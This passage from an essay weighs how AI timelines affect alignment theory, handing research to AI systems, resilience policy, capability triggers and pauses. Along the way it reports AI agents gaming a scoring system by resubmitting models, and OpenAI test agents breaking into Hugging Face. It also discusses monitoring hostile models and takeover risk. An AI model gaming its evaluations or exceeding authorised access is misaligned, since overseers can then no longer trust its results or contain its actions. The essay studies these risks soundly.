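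Cannell's history is about inventing a technology, but people often make a technology safer after it is in use. Cars had been on the road for decades before most of them had seat belts. It may therefore still be possible to make a technology safe when it is too late to influence its invention, though this is little reassurance if the first serious failure of an AI system could be permanent.

Another commenter, sudo, thought that some work, such as defining agency, becomes useful only after a long effort, so the advice to look for better ideas is too vague to cover every timeline longer than 18 months. Wentworth disagreed that such work takes so long to become useful. He expects the progress that matters to come from solving problems that hold back many approaches at once, so each solution should help with something fairly soon. His own work on abstraction began in agent foundations and might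 also help people interpret current models. If most good theory is useful along the way like this, short timelines reduce its value much less than its final goal would suggest, but the date matters a great deal if theory is useful only when complete.

### Benson-Tilsen's case for helping in 20 or 50 years

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks that too few people work on projects suited to a late arrival of AGI. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, an essay from around 2023, he gave AGI a 3–10% chance of arriving in the next 10 to 15 years and a further 40–45% chance in the 45 years after that, with a median around 2075. He expected AGI to need several more major ideas about intelligence. Many of these depend on earlier ones, so he thought adding researchers would speed up progress very little. He also thought large language models had fixed, partial concepts that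 they could not rework for new situations as people do. However, he said he had almost no idea how much more understanding AGI would need.

His advice doesn't depend entirely on those numbers. He also believes that everyone would die if AGI arrived within five years, so he advises people who can't change that outcome to work on something that would help later. This is the pessimist's side of Delaney's argument, and even someone with short timelines can find it persuasive.

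But the premise that early arrival is hopeless is hard to defend. In lectures in November 2026, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if companies build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He is one of the most alarmed people in the field, and even on his estimate, a great deal could still be saved if timelines are short.

Benson-Tilsen has another argument, which holds even if the consensus is right that timelines are short. Suppose ten funders agree about which projects matter most, and each pays for the top three without checking what the others fund. The top three get funded ten times over and the fourth gets nothing. If everyone expects AGI within ten years, a project that wouldn't help for thirty years never gets funded, and after a while people stop proposing such projects. This is a good reason for the field to keep some slow work going, though it is little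 help in deciding how much.

His main example is making people more intelligent, which Yudkowsky and Soares also favour. He argues that if ordinary people can't solve alignment in time but enhanced people could, getting enhanced people a year sooner is worth almost as much as delaying AGI by a year. That holds only if AGI comes late enough for the enhanced people to do the research.

### Nesov on handing unfinished work to AI

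Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, defends long-term theory without assuming that transformative AI will arrive late. He expects AI systems to eventually do much of the alignment research, or at least help with it. Somebody will then have to choose what the systems work on, from the lines of research that people already understand well enough to describe. People can tell the systems to pursue an agenda that exists on paper, even if it is hopelessly incomplete. Without one, they have to rely more on the systems' own judgement about what is worth studying.

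People can direct AI researchers better when the research agenda is clearer. So it can be important to advance the agenda as far as possible in the years or months before AI progress accelerates, even on theory that would take people decades to finish. Suppose a theorist has a rough definition of what it means for an agent to accept correction, and knows that the definition fails when the agent can rewrite its own code. She may never fix it herself, but an AI system could start from that failure. Nesov has agent foundations and decision theory in mind. Methods for interpreting or controlling current models don't need this argument, because they may be useful soon anyway.

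The argument depends on the order of events rather than the date. AI has to become good at alignment research before it becomes too dangerous to use, with enough time in between for it to finish the work. This could turn out to be true or false whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2050.

Short timelines also change what a theorist should produce. One reader of the post thought that handing work to AI requires, above all, a way to check whether an answer is right and evidence about whether the approach can work. A theorist on a long timeline might try to prove the easier theorems first, but with two years left she might do better to write down exactly what a solution must satisfy and leave the theorems to AI. Another reader compared alignment with research on ageing, where scientists have to follow people for many years and no AI can go back and collect the data. That comparison weakens the case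 for doing theory now, because theory is mostly thinking, which is what AI is most likely to speed up.

### How much of the value survives?

Charbel-Raphaël, replying to Nesov, agreed that half a paper on decision theory would be better than nothing for a future AI researcher, but thought short timelines would still make such work about ten times less useful. If AGI is months or a few years away, every hour spent on deep theory is an hour not spent testing current models or working on policy. The theory may also be wrong, in which case giving it to AI systems could entrench a bad idea. People who have spent years on theory would naturally welcome an argument that it still matters, which is a reason to examine the argument carefully but doesn't show that it is false.

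The size of the reduction matters a lot. Suppose, again using invented values, that a year of theory is worth 100 if transformative AI arrives late enough for people to finish the work, and a year of practical safety research is worth 40 whenever AI arrives. The table shows how likely early arrival can be before practical research becomes the better choice.

| Value of the theory if AI arrives early | Theory is the better choice if the chance of early arrival is |
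|---|---|
| 0, because nobody can use it | Below 60% |
| 10, after a tenfold reduction | Below 67% |
| 30 | Below 86% |
| 50 | At any level |

If the value falls tenfold, the possibility of a hand-off changes the decision only for someone who puts the chance of early arrival between 60% and 67%. If half the value survived, theory would beat the practical project on every timeline. Nesov gives no number, and Charbel-Raphaël's factor is a guess. Nesov's argument shows that unfinished theory can be worth something on short timelines, but not that it is the best use of a researcher's time.

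### Who would direct the AI researchers?

A hand-off also fails if nobody tells the AI systems to do the work. In the discussion under Nesov's post, Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that an AI company's leaders, or AI systems the leaders defer to, would choose what a large AI workforce studies. A theory they don't respect would probably go unused. He therefore advised theorists to make their work credible, agree on how it would help, and stay on good terms with the companies, which may want human experts to supervise the AI systems' research. He also advised postponing engineering-heavy projects until AI makes engineering cheap.

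Wentworth thought this gave company leaders too much importance. Several companies have models of similar quality, and if one keeps selling access, outside researchers can use its model for their own agenda. On this view, theorists should learn to work well with AI instead of trying to impress executives.

Lucas Teixeira replied that the companies own most of the computing power. If AI can do AI research, the companies will use more of it themselves, and outsiders will fall behind. Thane Ruthenis added that companies may stop selling their best models once those models are very useful to hackers or competitors. A 90-day gap between two companies may also matter much more when progress is fast, because it could then separate models as different as GPT-2 and GPT-4.

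The evidence since then somewhat favours Teixeira and Ruthenis. METR found in the autumn of 2026 that some Anthropic employees were using an internal model more capable than the others available to them, so a company can use its best systems before outsiders have them. Wentworth could still be right about work that needs little computing power, which includes much of agent foundations. A mathematician with last year's model may make a lot of progress on a theoretical problem. But if AI progress is very fast, her results may come too late for the companies to use.

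### AI researchers with a score to improve

When Nesov wrote his post, there was little evidence about whether AI could take over alignment research. Two 2026 studies tested this on very different tasks.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an Anthropic study in which AI agents tried to fix ten known faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get round a model's safety rules. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one fault at a time in a small open model. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents could see one another's results and continued for up to 48 hours or until they stopped improving. They could not copy answers from a stronger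 model, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

For every fault, the agents' top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. After searching for an average of 6.4 hours, the agents had a better method than the best human one on all seven faults for which people submitted ideas.

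The comparison favours the agents, as noted in the study. They could try a method, see the score and try again, while the people had one attempt and no feedback. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150, so some of its lead was probably luck. Of the 1,601 methods, 39 involved cheating, most often by submitting the same model again in the hope of a better score.

Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the human ideas made no difference to the scores. This seems to count directly against Nesov, but all 60 runs began with the same survey of published research, almost all of it presumably by people, so the experiment didn't test how agents would do without earlier human work. Other results suggest that this work influenced them a good deal. 98% of their methods against flattery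 followed one approach that was already prominent in the literature. In a single run without the survey, the agents closed 21% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 29%. So published work still steers what AI researchers try, even though one more idea may add little in a field that already has many.

Foundational theory has no equivalent of the score that made this search work. An agent can try 150 ways to make a model less deceptive and keep the one that scores best, but nobody has a test for ranking definitions of agency.

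### AI researchers with an open question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested AI on work closer to what a theorist would want to hand over. The test used the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, one about the personalities that language models adopt and one about detecting when a model's data has changed. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 to spend on AI use and additional credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded its work as they would a submission to a leading conference.

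Human experts rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including reviewing the literature, repairing their own computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Most of the experts surveyed beforehand had not expected this. The agents' hypotheses also resembled the original authors' early ideas, but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them quickly. In the first project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. An AI reviewer kept rejecting the drafts for many of the same faults that the human experts later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach.

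This matters for Nesov's argument because the agents already had what he wants people to provide, a clear question from experts who understood it, but couldn't judge whether they had answered it. They were also quickest to abandon their most ambitious ideas, so a researcher like them could easily abandon a theory that needs years of work before it shows any result.

The evidence is limited because Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions, both empirical, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways on one of the questions. But companies have released stronger models since, so the study is better evidence that a hand-off would have failed in mid-2026 than that it will fail in 2028.

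### What a theorist could hand over

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute draw a distinction that helps explain why the two studies turned out so differently. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), they separate *crisp* tasks, where experts can agree whether an answer is right, from *fuzzy* ones, where they may not. Proving a theorem is a crisp task. Fuzzy tasks include deciding what an experiment implies about a future model and which lines of research deserve more effort.

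Foundational theory includes both kinds of task. Christiano's lectures describe maths as something AI has already automated, and if that is even roughly right, a theorist with a precise conjecture may soon be able to leave the proof to AI. But automating proofs would not settle which conjectures are the right ones to prove, since someone could prove a hundred theorems about a definition of agency that has nothing to do with real AI systems.

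On fuzzy tasks, Bowkis and colleagues worry that people would accept bad work without noticing, even from AI that isn't trying to deceive them. Developers train AI systems to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people miss. Copies of one model may also make the same mistake, in which case a thousand papers that agree could provide little more evidence than one. For much of the nineteenth century, physicists believed that light travelled through an "aether", until experiments corrected them. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct their mistakes if the experiment is releasing a superintelligence.

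This supports part of Nesov's case and part of Charbel-Raphaël's. People should concentrate on definitions and on choosing the direction, because AI is least reliable there and its errors are hardest to catch. But if they choose the wrong direction, a large AI workforce could build on the mistake much faster than a few human theorists would.

### Google DeepMind's "anytime" approach

Companies building AI can't assume that a theory will be ready when they need it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind plans to avoid depending on one. The lab wants its safety work to be "anytime", meaning that it could quickly put a set of protections in place whenever they became necessary. It concentrates on measures that fit the way companies already train models, and improves them as it goes. It plans to train the model to behave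 well, partly by using AI to help people judge the model's actions. Monitoring the model and restricting what it can access are meant to limit the damage if that training fails.

Shah and colleagues explain that their forecast led them to choose a safety approach that is ready at any time. They are highly uncertain about timelines and find it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030. They acknowledge that other approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but doubt that these would be ready in time. Someone sure that AGI would arrive no earlier than 2060 would have little reason to accept weaker protection to have it now.

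Suppose an anytime programme would cut the risk of catastrophe by 25% if AGI arrives in three years and by 45% if it arrives in twenty, while a theoretical programme would have no effect in three years but cut the risk by 80% in twenty. If the risk is the same on both dates, the anytime programme is better only when the chance of early arrival is above about 58%. A "plausible" chance could easily be lower than that, so DeepMind's choice needs further support.

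Shah and colleagues leave the special dangers of superintelligence to later research, and expect that AI systems may do most of it. Each generation of aligned AI would help to align the next, a process they call *bootstrapping*. If today's practical work produces AI that can later develop the theory, that work is worth more on long timelines than the 45% in the example. But only the training measures can achieve this. Monitoring might stop a hostile model from doing serious damage, but nobody could rely on that model to do its best at aligning its successor.

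In a similar small test, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 brought the unfinished model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The test covered only the same ten faults, and the unfinished model had already received some alignment training. The result is encouraging for bootstrapping over one small step in capability, where someone can measure the result.

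The approach also assumes companies will keep building AI in roughly the present way, and much of the evidence for this extends only to 2030. If a new kind of AI replaced today's, DeepMind would have to rethink many of its plans. This is the point Paleka made in 2022, and it means that an anytime programme is most reliable on the short timelines for which DeepMind designed it.

A researcher writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog similarly argues that alignment researchers should prioritize a plan that could work without a deep understanding of the problem. In the researcher's view, a definitive solution to alignment could easily take many years, and with little regulation and strong competition, nobody can count on companies to wait for it.

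### The Alignment Research Center's long bet

Some people with short timelines still pursue theoretical research. Paul Christiano, who thinks there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, returned to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in the summer of 2026. Rob Wiblin describes ARC's work as a theoretical backup plan in case today's methods fail completely.

ARC wants to explain how a neural network produces its behaviour well enough to predict what it will do in new situations. By analogy, a person can estimate how often a random number near one million is prime by testing thousands of them, or can use number theory to calculate that the answer is about one in fourteen. With large AI models, people can so far only test. Testing is a poor way to find a model that behaves well until it has a chance to seize power, because the tests may never include that chance. ARC hopes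 to calculate how likely such behaviour is and then train models to avoid it. According to *Competing with sampling*, ARC has since 2025 pursued the more specific goal of predicting a network's outputs better than random testing can.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. If they do, he expects governments and companies to gain a few months or years at most. That time would be chaotic, with people occupied by immediate threats and AI not yet reliable at conceptual research. He thinks AI would help, but not enough to make earlier preparation irrelevant. Nesov also favors doing theory now, but he wants people to prepare the work because he expects AI to finish it, while Christiano wants them to get as far as they can because AI may not be able to finish it in time.

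He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He estimates that its work over the next few years might cut the risk of a takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%, which is a large reduction for a single organisation to achieve, though small for the world. ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks it studies.

The main argument against the bet, which Christiano raises in the comments on *Returning to ARC*, is that existing methods could probably work if people applied them well enough, and that a takeover may happen because they don't. Suppose existing methods have a 25% chance of breaking down, and that a backup helps only if they do, while better use of existing methods helps only if they don't. A researcher should then join ARC only if her work there, when needed, would do more than three times as much good as improving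 existing methods would do in the other cases. This could be true of a gifted mathematician but not of a good engineer. One commenter thinks that none of the techniques companies now use could work on much more capable AI. If so, 25% is far too low and the case for a backup is much stronger.

ARC's bet suits short timelines better than most foundational research does, for two reasons. Christiano thinks that if it is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, so its staff could still move to other work. ARC is also hiring someone to automate as much of its research as possible, so it is starting to hand work over to AI now instead of leaving that to whoever is in charge later. A theorist who can't tell for twenty years whether their agenda is failing has neither advantage, and loses far more if AGI arrives in 2028.

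## Do resilience measures and capability triggers remove the need for a date?

A researcher can plan for one arrival date and leave the others to colleagues, but a government has to deal with whichever date turns out to be right. Several kinds of policy might let it plan without choosing a date. It can make society better at absorbing harm whenever it comes, require safeguards when AI systems reach a certain ability instead of by a certain year, or slow AI development to gain some control over the date.

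### Resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, want policymakers to focus on *resilience*, a society's ability to withstand harm and keep working. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that AI will spread gradually and that people will stay in control of it. They don't expect to persuade everyone who fears superintelligence, and they doubt that evidence will settle the dispute, so they think governments need policies that people on both sides can accept.

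Narayanan and Kapoor also reject expected-value calculations about AI risk. Insurers can price car insurance from records of many earlier accidents, and poker players can work out the odds from the rules, but nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes or a precise model of how one would happen. Forecasters' estimates are therefore personal judgements, which often differ by factors of ten or more. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that policymakers should instead choose measures that will help, or at least do no harm, even if their main assumptions are wrong.

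Much of what Narayanan and Kapoor's essay proposes doesn't depend on knowing when transformative AI will arrive. Protecting a free press helps a country cope with many shocks besides AI. Governments can hire technical experts, set up early warning systems and protect whistleblowers without knowing what AI will be able to do in 2035. The essay calls these "no regret" policies.

Narayanan and Kapoor put some other measures in a separate category, including open releases of AI models, which let anyone download and run them. Open releases spread power and give defenders better tools if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing such measures cautiously "for now", while preparing to change course.

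That advice depends on a forecast. Once a company has released a model openly, nobody can recall the copies. A government that expects superintelligence next year has little time to notice a mistake, while one that expects it in 2060 can first watch what happens to many generations of weaker models. A government that declines to give a probability still has to make this judgement, just as the funder using minimax regret still had to decide which dates were possible.

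"No regret" is also an overstatement, because even a useful early warning system takes money and staff from something else. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, use the more careful phrase "low-regret" in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They think some preparation is justified even though nobody knows how much automated research would speed up AI progress. Such policies may well be worthwhile on every timeline, but they aren't necessarily the best use of a budget on any of them.

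### How long does resilience take to build?

Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence comes from computer security. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they describe how early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage. Defenders responded with better software updates, automated testing and rewards for reporting flaws, without restricting access to computers. Protection against biological attacks can work similarly. A company that screens orders for synthetic DNA can stop a terrorist whether the idea came from a chatbot or a textbook.

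These defences don't depend on who built the AI or when, but they take time. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the internet's early years were painful, when 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites, and think schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now.

Resilience measures take time to put in place. Suppose an AI company discovers that its model can break into a common type of hospital software, and models with the same ability become available to everyone six months later. If a hospital needs 18 months to replace the software and starts on the day of the discovery, attackers have a year to strike. Starting a year earlier would close the gap, but the hospital would have to guess that the ability was coming.

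The hospital example also shows why resilience and restrictions can complement each other. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on access to advanced AI can gain at most a few months, because openly available models follow closely behind the best ones, so they conclude that resilience should be the priority. But three extra months would shorten the hospital's period of danger by a quarter, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could give defenders useful time.

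### AGI Rideout

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, apply a similar idea to relations between the United States and China. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop defences against an opponent's AI-enabled weapons. They present the strategy as a means of avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, rather than of winning the race or slowing it down.

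The name comes from nuclear strategy. In the 1950s, each superpower feared that the other could destroy its weapons in a surprise attack, which gave both a reason to act fast in a crisis. By the late 1960s, both had weapons that could survive an attack, so leaders could wait. A country that could withstand an opponent's temporary lead in AI would likewise have less reason to bomb the opponent's data centres before the lead grew.

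In a podcast for RAND (2026), Mueller compares the transition to a boat going through rapids. The government has limited influence over the speed of the water and can't see far ahead, so it should concentrate on keeping the boat upright. This is reasonable for a country that doesn't know when AGI will arrive. But Frelinger expects the transition to be potentially much longer than some people imagine, because AI will develop unevenly across fields, and the nuclear transition that inspired the strategy took more than a decade. If AI goes from automating research to providing military dominance within a year, the United States would have to rely mostly on defences it had already built.

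*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) offers a reason to build resilience that even people who care mainly about winning might accept. It treats competition in AI partly as a marathon, in which countries accumulate benefits from AI minus their losses from accidents and misuse. A country that handles accidents well would then gain an advantage over one that doesn't. This argument is stronger on long timelines, where the benefits have years to accumulate, and gives less reason to divert effort from a race that will end in 2028.

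### RAND's warning about the shortest timelines

Sarma and colleagues also recommend investing in general capacities that are valuable across scenarios. For governments, that means people who understand AI, the ability to test it, ways to track its progress and forums where countries can coordinate. Because these capacities are general, they would still be useful if a quite different kind of AI replaced today's. They distinguish these investments from policies that suit only some timelines, such as strict near-term safety rules or waiting to see what happens to jobs.

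A common argument for preparing early is that doing too little would do far more harm than doing too much. Sarma and colleagues give it some weight but point out that it can justify almost any amount of spending. Premature rules can also favour large companies over start-ups and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions lost as a result.

Sarma and colleagues name three scenarios for these investments: arrival in 2030, arrival in 2050 and a fundamentally different form of AI. They acknowledge that the claim is weaker on shorter timelines. Some leaders of AI companies expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, and many of the preparations may not be ready by then. Sarma and colleagues conclude that governments should begin immediately and prioritize what they can do quickly.

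Better unemployment insurance and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs take years to legislate and set up. An official who expects AGI in 2040 could start with those, while one who expects it in 2028 might do better to hire ten people who can test models.

### Where the authors of *AI 2027* and their critics agree

If any policies suit every timeline, people with very different forecasts should be able to agree on them. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. The essay lists eleven points of agreement, several of which concern policy. The table gives some of these points and the disagreements that remain.

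| Shared position | Remaining disagreement |
|---|---|
| Invest in alignment, but also build controls that work if it fails | The *AI 2027* authors expect those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman |
| Don't give current AI autonomous control of critical systems | The *AI 2027* authors might allow it later, with rigorous evidence of safety |
| Require transparency and independent audits, and protect whistleblowers | None stated |
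| Build expertise about AI in government | None stated |
| Watch for a secret intelligence explosion | Narayanan and Kapoor expect real-world obstacles to prevent a runaway gain in ability |

This is the best evidence so far that some policies are worthwhile whenever transformative AI arrives, though they were not ranked against other uses of the money. The demand for independent audits is also specific enough for a legislature to act on, which is what Stix and Maas want from such agreements.

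All five also thought that "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything at least as well as top humans, would probably not arrive before 2029, though the three who worked on *AI 2027* only barely agreed. Their medians were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland. A year later, Kokotajlo and Lifland expected a different milestone, a Superhuman AI Researcher, in 2027.

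The case for audits still holds after this change, though the audits may have to be different. An annual inspection could work well if AI progresses steadily but miss an intelligence explosion that takes four months. Similarly, Sarma and colleagues think monitoring would need to be much more frequent if transformative AI arrived in the late 2020s.

The wider dispute also continues. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea that people should not prepare for risks that aren't immediate enough. Agreement has also achieved little so far. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their follow-up, they had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency and audits. They blame the political difficulty of passing laws and coordinating agencies, which is another reason to expect resilience to take a long time.

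### From a threshold to a safeguard

A *capability trigger* requires a safeguard once an AI system reaches a stated ability, whatever the date. Sarma and colleagues favour this approach for security, because a model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if no company sells it. They would base other policies on other evidence, for example by tying help for workers to actual job losses.

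A trigger works in four steps:

1. The developer or regulator defines a threshold, such as the ability to break into well-defended computer systems without human help.
2. It chooses tests that would show whether a model is close to the threshold, and decides how often to run them.
3. It specifies the safeguards that a model above the threshold needs, such as stronger protection against theft.
4. If the tests show that a model has crossed the threshold, or can't rule it out, the developer must have those safeguards in place before going further.

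No step in a capability-trigger rule specifies a year, so people who expect dangerous AI hacking ability in 2027 and people who expect it in 2045 can agree to the same rule today, and neither group has to accept a safeguard before it is needed.

But a safeguard takes time to build and has to be ready before a model crosses the threshold, so developers use early-warning thresholds. Suppose the safeguard takes ten months to build and the developer tests its models every two months. In the worst case, a model crosses the early-warning threshold just after a test, and the safeguard is ready a year later. If models take 14 months to get from the early-warning threshold to the dangerous ability, the developer has two months to spare. If progress becomes 1.9 times as fast, as METR estimated for Anthropic, they take just over seven months and the safeguard is more than four months late.

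A capability trigger therefore replaces a forecast of when AGI will arrive with a forecast of how fast models will improve between two thresholds. The second forecast is easier to make because developers can observe recent progress, but it fails in the same circumstances that make short timelines dangerous. Sarma and colleagues in effect reintroduce a date when they advise that security policies assume the shorter of the plausible timelines.

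They also warn against treating thresholds as "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. AI systems have passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks that once seemed remarkable, but no single milestone changed policy much. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, and people disagree about what counts as crossing one. Sarma and colleagues would instead use them to prompt a reassessment, for example if AI automates more than half of AI research. This avoids committing a government to the wrong response, but a company that wants to continue can argue its case at every reassessment.

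### OpenAI's seven months

Little time can pass between one capability threshold and the next. In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as "High" in cyber capability at launch for the first time, as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). About seven months later, on 1 September, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the more dangerous "Critical" level, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026).

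If OpenAI had waited for the High level before starting work on a safeguard for the Critical level, and that work had taken a year, the safeguard would have been five months late. But the seven months is the time between two announcements, and the gap between the abilities could have been longer or shorter.

The trigger did change what OpenAI did. In early August, the company said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). When it released Astra in September, it limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). But the pause suggests that some controls were not ready when the company first needed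 them.

OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face in July, weeks before that announcement, during a test of their hacking ability. Safeguards that begin at release would not have prevented this. Developers need some safeguards before they can safely test whether a model has crossed the threshold, so those must be ready earlier than the rule requires.

### Anthropic's weaker pledge to pause

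A developer does not need to forecast the gap between thresholds if it is willing to pause development until its safeguards are ready. The same rule applies whether the dangerous ability arrives in 2027 or 2045. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of rules for handling increasingly capable models, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards.

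Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy instead relies on published safety plans and regular risk reports.

A reasonable argument for the change is that if a careful company stops while its rivals continue, the rivals build the dangerous model anyway and the careful company loses influence over what happens next. But the change makes Anthropic's response depend on how close its competitors are, which is unrelated to how dangerous its own model is. If Anthropic's lead is small, its safeguards have to be ready on time, so it again needs to know how fast its models will improve.

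A law that made every leading company pause at the same threshold would remove the competitive reason to continue. It would have to apply to foreign companies too, so it would need an international agreement.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) describes such an agreement in detail. The scenario, called Plan A, is a recommendation, not its authors' best guess about what will happen. In 2029, the United States and China agree to avoid a reckless race. Companies must publish all their AI research, so governments can see what everyone is doing and dozens of companies can catch up with the leaders. The countries also accept "mutually assured compute destruction", a version of nuclear deterrence in which the targets are computing facilities. AI continues to improve slowly, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

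The authors favour a deal because they think AI companies have no adequate plan for controlling superintelligence. The authors don't expect the leading company to have much of a lead or to slow down alone. Even if that company solved alignment, a handful of people would control the world's only superintelligent systems for some months. Public research would make it harder for any group to get that far ahead.

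Semafor compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put aside politics and greed. But its reporter also notes that today's AI could support years of innovation and economic growth even if frontier development stopped, so a pause would sacrifice less of both. Kokotajlo told the publication, "We're not exactly de-growthers."

In Plan A, the arrival date depends largely on policy. A successful deal delays superintelligence to 2040, whether it would otherwise have come in 2031 or 2035. But the original date still determines how long governments have to negotiate. In the scenario, full automation would have come in 2030 without a deal, so the 2029 agreement is just in time. If a Superhuman AI Researcher would instead arrive in 2027, as in Lifland and colleagues' November forecast, a 2029 deal would be about two years too late. Governments would need a schedule closer to Jurkovic's,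 with a pause or sharp slowdown within a year.

### Bostrom's model of when to launch

Nick Bostrom (2026) also treats the date as a choice, but reaches a different conclusion about where to slow down. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Waiting gives safety research time to reduce the risk of catastrophe, but people die in the meantime.

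His basic model counts only the interests of people alive today. They have 40 years left on average, and a successful launch would raise this to about 1,400 years by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise their life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 is about 40.

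People can also launch later. Let *p₀* be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, *r* the rate at which safety work reduces that chance, *m₀* the annual death rate before superintelligence (2.5%) and *m₁* the rate afterwards (about 0.07%). The best time to wait is

*t\* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]*

and if this is negative, people should launch at once. Roughly, waiting another year makes sense while it lowers the risk of the launch by more than the chance that a person will die that year and miss a launch that would have succeeded. The formula gives these waiting times.

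| Risk of launching today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

The percentages are proportional, so a 50% risk that falls by 10% in a year becomes 45%. Long waits make sense only if the risk is high and falls fairly slowly. If it falls fast, a short wait brings most of the benefit, and if it hardly falls, waiting usually achieves little.

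These results depend heavily on whose interests count. Bostrom leaves future generations out of this model, so the only loss from extinction is the remaining lives of people now alive. Someone who also cares about people who might live later would accept a much longer delay to reduce the risk of extinction, as Bostrom showed in 2003. Even among people alive today, the old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young and healthy.

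### A pause after AGI exists

Bostrom then divides the wait into the years before anyone can build AGI and a deliberate pause afterwards. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after AGI becomes possible, because researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many versions of the model, the best plan is to pause for some months or a few years once AGI is possible. In some, the best plan also includes reaching AGI sooner than it would otherwise have come.

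This plan works like a capability trigger, since the pause begins when AGI is ready and not in a given year. But the best length for the pause still depends on when AGI arrives. Suppose the risk is 50% today, falls by 5% a year until AGI exists, and halves each year after that. If AGI takes two years, the risk is 45% when it arrives, and the formula gives a pause of 3.7 years. If AGI takes twenty years, the risk has fallen to 18% and the pause should last 2.4 years.

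Someone must also be able to pause for that long. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use its lead for extra safety work, because this needs no new bureaucracy and ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, so a 3.7-year pause would need governments and probably a treaty. Governments would have to prepare the pause before AGI arrived, so on the two-year timeline they would have two years to arrange the longer pause.

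Bostrom and Plan A disagree in practice mainly about when to slow down. If people can reliably stop once they have AGI, it makes sense to save the delay for when it adds the most safety. If competition makes stopping impossible by then, they need to slow down earlier, even though each year of delay achieves less. Anthropic's revised pledge is some evidence for the second view.

### Objections to slowing down

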